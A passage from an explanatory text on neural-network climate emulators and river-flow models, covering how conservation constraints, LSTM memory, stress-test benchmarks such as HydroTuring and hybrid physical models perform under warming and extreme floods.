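The energy constraint could not replace the data because the emulator also predicts the energy flows at the top and bottom of the atmosphere. If those flows are wrong, the correction balances the budget around the wrong total. The correction also changes the temperature by the same amount everywhere, even if the error is over land. Clark and colleagues kept the constraint because it made the energy budget steadier and easier to interpret without reducing accuracy.

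The random simulations in the training data warmed the sea by up to about 5 kelvin and allowed carbon dioxide up to 16 times the recent level, so the tests with warmer seas and quadrupled carbon dioxide were new combinations within the training range. Rasp and colleagues' network, trained on two climates, also succeeded in climates between them.

### When a correction hides the error

A hard constraint can also create a misleading result. When carbon dioxide quadrupled, global rainfall fell by almost 1 millimetre a day in the older emulator with the simplified ocean, roughly ten times the drop in the physics-based model. Clark and colleagues attribute most of this to the moisture correction. Suppose 3.0 millimetres of water evaporate each day and the emulator wrongly adds 1.0 millimetre to the vapour in the air. The correction then sets rainfall to 2.0 millimetres, which balances the water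 budget but turns the vapour error into a rainfall error.

*Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (2026) describes a similar failure during training. A correction closed the water budget exactly in every output, but the rainfall the network predicted before correction became far too low. The standard conservation check did not detect this because it covered only the corrected output. The paper tests an alternative that also compares the uncorrected rainfall with the data and penalises the imbalance, then applies the correction at the end.

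Modellers can simulate the climate at any level of carbon dioxide, but observations cover only one history. Clark and colleagues' emulator was trained entirely on a physics-based model's output, so it inherits that model's errors. They leave open whether a network can match observations better than such models and still respond plausibly when sea temperature and carbon dioxide change separately. Some emulators trained only on records of past weather, without carbon dioxide as an input, respond more realistically to a uniformly warmer sea than a version of ACE2 trained the same way, so the architecture may matter too.

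## River flow: networks that forecast floods but misjudge rain and warming

A warmer climate also changes rivers, and here networks have more observations to learn from, because gauges have recorded the daily flow of thousands of rivers. A rainfall-runoff model estimates the flow at a gauge from the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains to that point. The water obeys a simple budget:

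rain and snow = river flow + evaporation + change in storage

Traditional physical models follow water through a few stores, such as soil, snow and groundwater, which hydrologists often call buckets. Neural networks trained on many catchments at once now usually forecast daily river flow better than these models.

Hydrologists commonly score a forecast by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average)²

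A perfect forecast scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0. At 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of what always predicting the average would give.

### A network with a memory for snow

Today's flow can depend on snow that fell five months ago, so a river network needs a long memory. The standard choice is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a relative of the recurrent network in PREIG. It usually covers the past 365 days, and its memory is a set of values c that it updates every day:

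c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

Here g is new information from the day's weather, and f, i and o are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the weather and its previous output h. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, the input gate i sets how much new information it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory affects the forecast. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the values in h plus a constant.

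One memory value could act as a snowpack. Suppose f stays at 1 all winter and each snowy day adds 0.01, so the value reaches 0.5 after 50 snowy days. In spring f drops to 0.9 and o opens, so the memory shrinks by a tenth a day while the forecast flow rises, much as melting snow feeds a river. Hydrologists have found memory values in trained LSTMs that closely follow separate measurements of snow and soil moisture, although nobody programmed them to.

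### A spring flood without any snow

Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, checked what such a network had learned about the Ishikari River in northern Japan. They trained an LSTM on daily precipitation and air temperature, and its NSE was 0.80 on three later years. They then gave it a year of average temperatures with no rain or snow.

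The network still predicted low flow in winter and a flood in spring, with a peak of 558 cubic metres per second, about half the usual spring level. Every spring in the training data had brought both warmth and melting snow, so the network could predict high water from warmth alone. Temperature stood in for the season, as price did in the two-season shop.

A second experiment used the same amount of precipitation every day from mid-October to mid-March and none for the rest of the year. The table compares the results with those for a year without precipitation.

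| Winter precipitation (mm a day) | Spring peak (m³ per second) | Share of the added water that reached the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 663 | 17% |
| 2 | 881 | 27% |
| 3 | 1,185 | 39% |
| 4 | 1,129 | 32% |
| 5 | slightly lower again | 27% |

In the real river, flow amounts to about 87 per cent of precipitation. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, since soil would absorb more water than usual after a rainless summer. But dry soil cannot explain why the predicted spring peak is lower when winter snowfall averages 4 millimetres a day instead of 3. This wrong-sign effect occurs within the range of winter averages in the training data (2.4 to 4.3 millimetres a day). The evidence comes from one river and one trained network, which Yokoo and colleagues chose as the most accurate of 100.

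### Four degrees of warming

Warming dries rivers mainly by increasing evaporation. Potential evapotranspiration (PET) is the amount of water that would leave the ground and plants if water never ran short. It depends on sunlight, humidity and wind as well as temperature. Some formulas estimate PET almost entirely from temperature. They work for past conditions because hot days are usually sunny, but they overestimate the increase in PET when only the temperature rises.

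Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, used this weakness as a test. They trained three physical models and three networks on rivers around the Great Lakes, once with a temperature-based PET formula and once with one based on the energy available for evaporation. The two formulas gave very similar values for the historical climate. They then raised every temperature by 4 °C, recalculated PET and left the other weather unchanged. A model that had learned the role of PET should predict much less water loss with the energy-based formula. The table gives the change in average flow at the median site.

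| Model | Temperature-based PET | Energy-based PET |
|---|---|---|
| Three physical models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
| LSTM | Similar to the physical models | −20% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Smaller loss than the physical models | Larger loss than the physical models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with a PET limit | Close to the physical models | Close to the physical models |

The plain LSTM predicted about the same water loss whichever formula for potential evapotranspiration (PET) was used, because it had learned how flow varied with temperature and largely ignored PET. Its predictions had the right sign, but with the more realistic formula the predicted loss was two to three times too large.

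More varied data did not solve the problem. Wi and Steinschneider also tested an LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, including much warmer places. Its inputs included temperature, sunlight and humidity, which largely determine PET, yet it predicted a 25 per cent loss of flow around the Great Lakes. To see why, they compared pairs of American catchments with nearly the same rainfall. Catchments that were 4 °C warmer had about 20 per cent less flow and about 20 per cent higher PET, but they also received about 9 per cent more sunlight. With sunlight held fixed, 4 °C of warming would raise PET by only about 11.5 per cent. The network apparently could not separate the effect of temperature from that of sunlight, even though it had both as inputs.

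### Limiting what can evaporate

A mass-conserving LSTM has a hard constraint that it must account for all the rain. Its memory cells store water in millimetres, and each day the network divides the rain among them using fractions that add up to one. The water then stays in these cells, flows into the river or goes to a "trash cell", which represents water lost from the catchment.

This closes the water budget but does not limit how much water can enter the trash cell, so the split between river and air can still be wrong. The fixed final layers of the cloud networks had the same weakness. On some days the trash cell received two to five times the evaporation estimated from satellite data.

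Wi and Steinschneider added one rule, which returns any loss above PET to the river:

river flow = water from the other cells + max(0, trash cell − PET)

If the other cells release 3 millimetres and the trash cell takes 5 on a day when PET is 2, the trash cell's excess of 3 millimetres also goes to the river, which receives 6 in total. With this rule, the network estimated evaporation about as well as the best physical models, although none of the models had been trained on evaporation data.

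The rule reduced accuracy only slightly. On 71 catchments left out of training, in years also left out, the median NSE was 0.68 for the plain LSTM, 0.65 for the mass-conserving one and 0.66 with the PET limit. Physical models with settings taken from a nearby catchment scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

The PET formula now determines the size of the warming response. With the temperature-based formula, the corrected network exaggerates the loss, as the physical models do. The rule also assumes that water leaves only by evaporation, which is false where people pump water out or where it seeps underground into another catchment.

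The networks also received fixed descriptions of each catchment, such as average temperature and dryness. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these to match the warmer climate, all three networks predicted more flow at 15 to 40 per cent of sites, and neither constraint prevented this wrong-sign effect. In an earlier study, they found that an LSTM trained on only 15 Californian catchments often predicted more annual flow under warming. Giving the LSTM a physical model's output as an extra input helped with some physical models but not others.

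Nobody has observed these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, so the physical models are the only benchmark. Changing the temperature alone also breaks its usual link with humidity and sunlight, which takes the networks outside their training data in a way that a real warmer climate might not.

### Altering the weather on purpose

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of stress test into a benchmark. The paper shows why an accuracy score is not enough by comparing two simple bucket models fitted to the same river record. The model that conserves water scores an NSE of 0.97, but the one that loses 15 per cent of its water still scores 0.93, well above the 0.75 that a widely used guideline rates as very good.

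HydroTuring has 37 tests, called probes, of which 24 concern water, 7 energy and 6 momentum. Many of them run a model twice on artificial weather, changing one thing between the runs, and check the difference against a physical limit. The program generates new weather from a random seed each time, so a model cannot memorise the cases. Each probe uses several seeds, and a model must pass on all of them. Li and colleagues checked that every probe passes models known to be correct and fails deliberately broken ones.

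They tested the released weights of an LSTM from a family of flood-forecasting models. It reports only river flow, so 26 probes did not apply to it, mostly because they need evaporation, storage or heat flows. It passed 5 of the other 11 and failed these 6:

| Test | Requirement | LSTM's result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Flow changes by at least 0.10 mm per mm of change in PET | 0.088 mm |
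| Add a 120 mm storm | Flow is never lower on a later day | Up to 0.18 mm a day lower |
| Make the largest storm up to ten times bigger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
| Stop the rain for two years | Flow keeps declining | Steady at about 0.3 mm a day |
| Let snow fall as rain | Total flow changes by less than 5% of that precipitation | 8.4% lower |
| Supply the same weather hourly instead of daily | Total flow agrees to within 10% of precipitation | 74% apart |

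The warming response had the right sign with all five seeds but was too weak with three of them. In the run shown in the table, 100 millimetres of extra PET reduced flow by about 9 millimetres, compared with 20 for a simple bucket model that conserves water. The Great Lakes LSTM overstated the effect. The weak response may come partly from the catchment descriptions, since the flood-forecasting LSTM responded more strongly when Li and colleagues updated them to match the warmer weather.

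The storm test showed a wrong-sign effect, with extra rain lowering the predicted flow on some later days. In the storm test with more rain, 526 millimetres were added, but the catchment's soil could hold only 320, so it could not have absorbed nearly all of it. The steady flow predicted through two rainless years resembles the spring flood predicted without snow on the Ishikari.

The five passes show that the network had learned some of the physics. It never responded to a storm before the rain fell, and it predicted more flow when the same storm hit a wetter catchment. It also settled to a steady flow under constant weather, kept total flow within physical limits and predicted the same depth of runoff for a larger catchment.

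These results do not show how well the full forecasting system works on real rivers. The probes use an invented catchment, and Li and colleagues had to estimate inputs such as air pressure and sunlight. They acknowledge that the benchmark cannot always distinguish a broken law from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. In the hourly test, for example, the network treats every step as a day. The 22 physical models in the study also failed often, passing 76 per cent of the probes that applied to them, against 74 per cent for the seven AI-based models.

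### When a closed water budget makes forecasts worse

*Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain LSTM with a mass-conserving one on rare floods. The plain LSTM did better, although it can create and destroy water. Both networks remained relatively accurate compared with two physical models, even when the training data contained no extreme events.

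One likely reason is that rainfall records contain errors, so the measured water does not balance as the real water does. Suppose 100 millimetres of rain fall on a catchment, the soil keeps 10 and the river carries 90. If wind blows some of the rain past the gauges, they may record only 80. A model that conserves the recorded water cannot send more than 80 millimetres to the river unless it draws on earlier storage. A plain LSTM trained on many storms in such catchments can learn to predict 90. The built-in law is in effect misspecified for the data, much as the Black-Scholes formula was for option prices.

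If the gauges record too much rain, the mass-conserving LSTM can send the surplus to its trash cell. The potential evapotranspiration (PET) limit makes the network's response to warming more realistic, but it also prevents most of this disposal, so the network is less able to compensate for such errors.

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that more water flowed out of two Oregon river basins during extreme floods than was recorded as rain. Models that conserve water underestimated both floods. The missing water could have come from snow that fell in earlier weeks, in which case the fault lies with the models' treatment of snow.

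Requiring a network to conserve mass usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, cites research in which a mass-conserving LSTM's median NSE was within 0.02 of a plain LSTM's, and notes that not having to balance the water budget explains only a small part of the networks' advantage over physical models.

Conserving mass also does not ensure that a network gets other behaviour right. HydroTuring included five versions of a different mass-conserving network, saved at different points in training. All five closed the water budget to within 0.001 per cent, yet each failed two to six other probes. One wrongly predicted less river flow when the same storm fell on wetter ground. That version had trained for far longer than the one with the fewest failures.

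### Putting a network inside a physical model

A hybrid model keeps the physical model's buckets and uses a network to set the numbers that control them. *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences* (Shen, Appling and colleagues, 2023) explains how to train the two together. If a computer can differentiate every equation in the physical model, gradient descent can trace an error in the predicted flow back through the buckets to the network's weights.

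Suppose a bucket holds 100 millimetres of water and releases a fraction k each day. The network sets k to 0.05, so the model predicts a flow of 5 millimetres, but the river carried 10. The derivative of the squared error with respect to k is 2 × (5 − 10) × 100 = −1,000, so training adjusts the weights to raise k. The water budget holds for any value of k the network outputs.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared a plain LSTM, a standard physical model called HBV, and a hybrid of the two on 531 American catchments. The hybrid uses an LSTM to control 16 copies of HBV and averages their predictions. To see how the models handle unseen extremes, they trained them only on years in which a river stayed below the level it exceeds about once in five years, and tested them on years in which it rose above that level.

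Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM was slightly better on flood peaks up to the 25-year flood. Above that, the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation from random starting weights. All the models did badly on the rarest floods, with typical errors of about 60 per cent.

The LSTM and the hybrid missed the largest floods for different reasons. The LSTM has a ceiling on the flow it can predict. Each value in h lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the final weights plus the constant. For example, with two memory values, weights of 30 and 10, and a constant of 5, it could never predict more than 45. In the trained LSTM the ceiling was about 84 millimetres a day, and some floods in the Pacific Northwest were larger. Training on the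 full record would raise the ceiling but not remove it. A similar ceiling may also help explain why HydroTuring's LSTM responded so little to giant storms.

The hybrid has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, and it did better on the rarest floods in that region. But its HBV component passes all water through slow-draining buckets, so the hybrid underestimates the peaks of floods caused by short, intense storms. The LSTM was more accurate in the dry centre of the country.

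A hybrid can also fail tests of altered weather. HydroTuring's hybrid, another version of HBV controlled by a neural network, passed the warming and giant-storm tests that the LSTM had failed. But after an added storm, its flow dropped 0.28 millimetres a day below the control, further than the LSTM's did. When snow fell as rain instead, the hybrid's total flow decreased by 35 per cent of that precipitation, compared with 8 per cent for the LSTM.

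### Rivers without gauges

Most rivers have no long flow record, so a useful model has to work on catchments it was not trained on. Shen and colleagues argue that hybrid models have an advantage when data are scarce, because their physical equations provide information that the training data lack.

Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, trained a hybrid model on smaller catchments around the world and tested it on 61 large rivers left out of training. On the 28 rivers with less human influence, its estimates of average annual runoff were off by 32 millimetres on average, compared with 62 and 75 for two established global water models. The share of rain reaching these rivers had changed differently from river to river, and the hybrid was the only model to capture much of that variation. This is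 good evidence that training on many catchments improves a physical model, but the study compared the hybrid with other physical models, not with an LSTM.

*Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) weights the predictions of several river models according to each catchment's characteristics and compares the results with an LSTM. On 17 basins treated as ungauged, the best version of the method beat the LSTM even when both had 70 other basins to learn from. The LSTM was especially unreliable with 20 to 30. LSTMs usually train on hundreds of catchments, however, and one trained on 141 around the Great Lakes easily beat physical models on unseen rivers.

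Researchers disagree about how much of a hybrid's accuracy comes from its physics. Xia points out that most of the gain comes from averaging 16 copies of HBV, since 16 copies with fixed settings scored 0.71 in one study, compared with 0.63 for a single copy. In another study, networks that controlled deliberately damaged physical models fitted the data almost as well as those that controlled intact ones, which shows that a flexible network can compensate for a wrong law.

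Xia tried improving the physical model instead. With help from AI agents, he repeatedly looked for errors in a simple bucket model, proposed a physical cause for each and kept the changes that improved predictions. The result, CaRT+, has 35 settings per catchment and no network making daily adjustments. The table compares its median NSE with those of two kinds of LSTM given the same inputs.

| Catchments | CaRT+ | Plain LSTM | LSTM variant |
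|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

Xia had not used the Australian catchments while developing the model, so they are the fairest test of its structure. When he averaged three trained copies of each model, the LSTMs kept a small lead of 0.003 to 0.012. These scores are for recorded weather, on which the leaky bucket also did well, but CaRT+ cannot leak because its equations conserve water. They also make water flow from higher to lower potential, which fixes the direction of every flow, so the data have to determine only the sizes.
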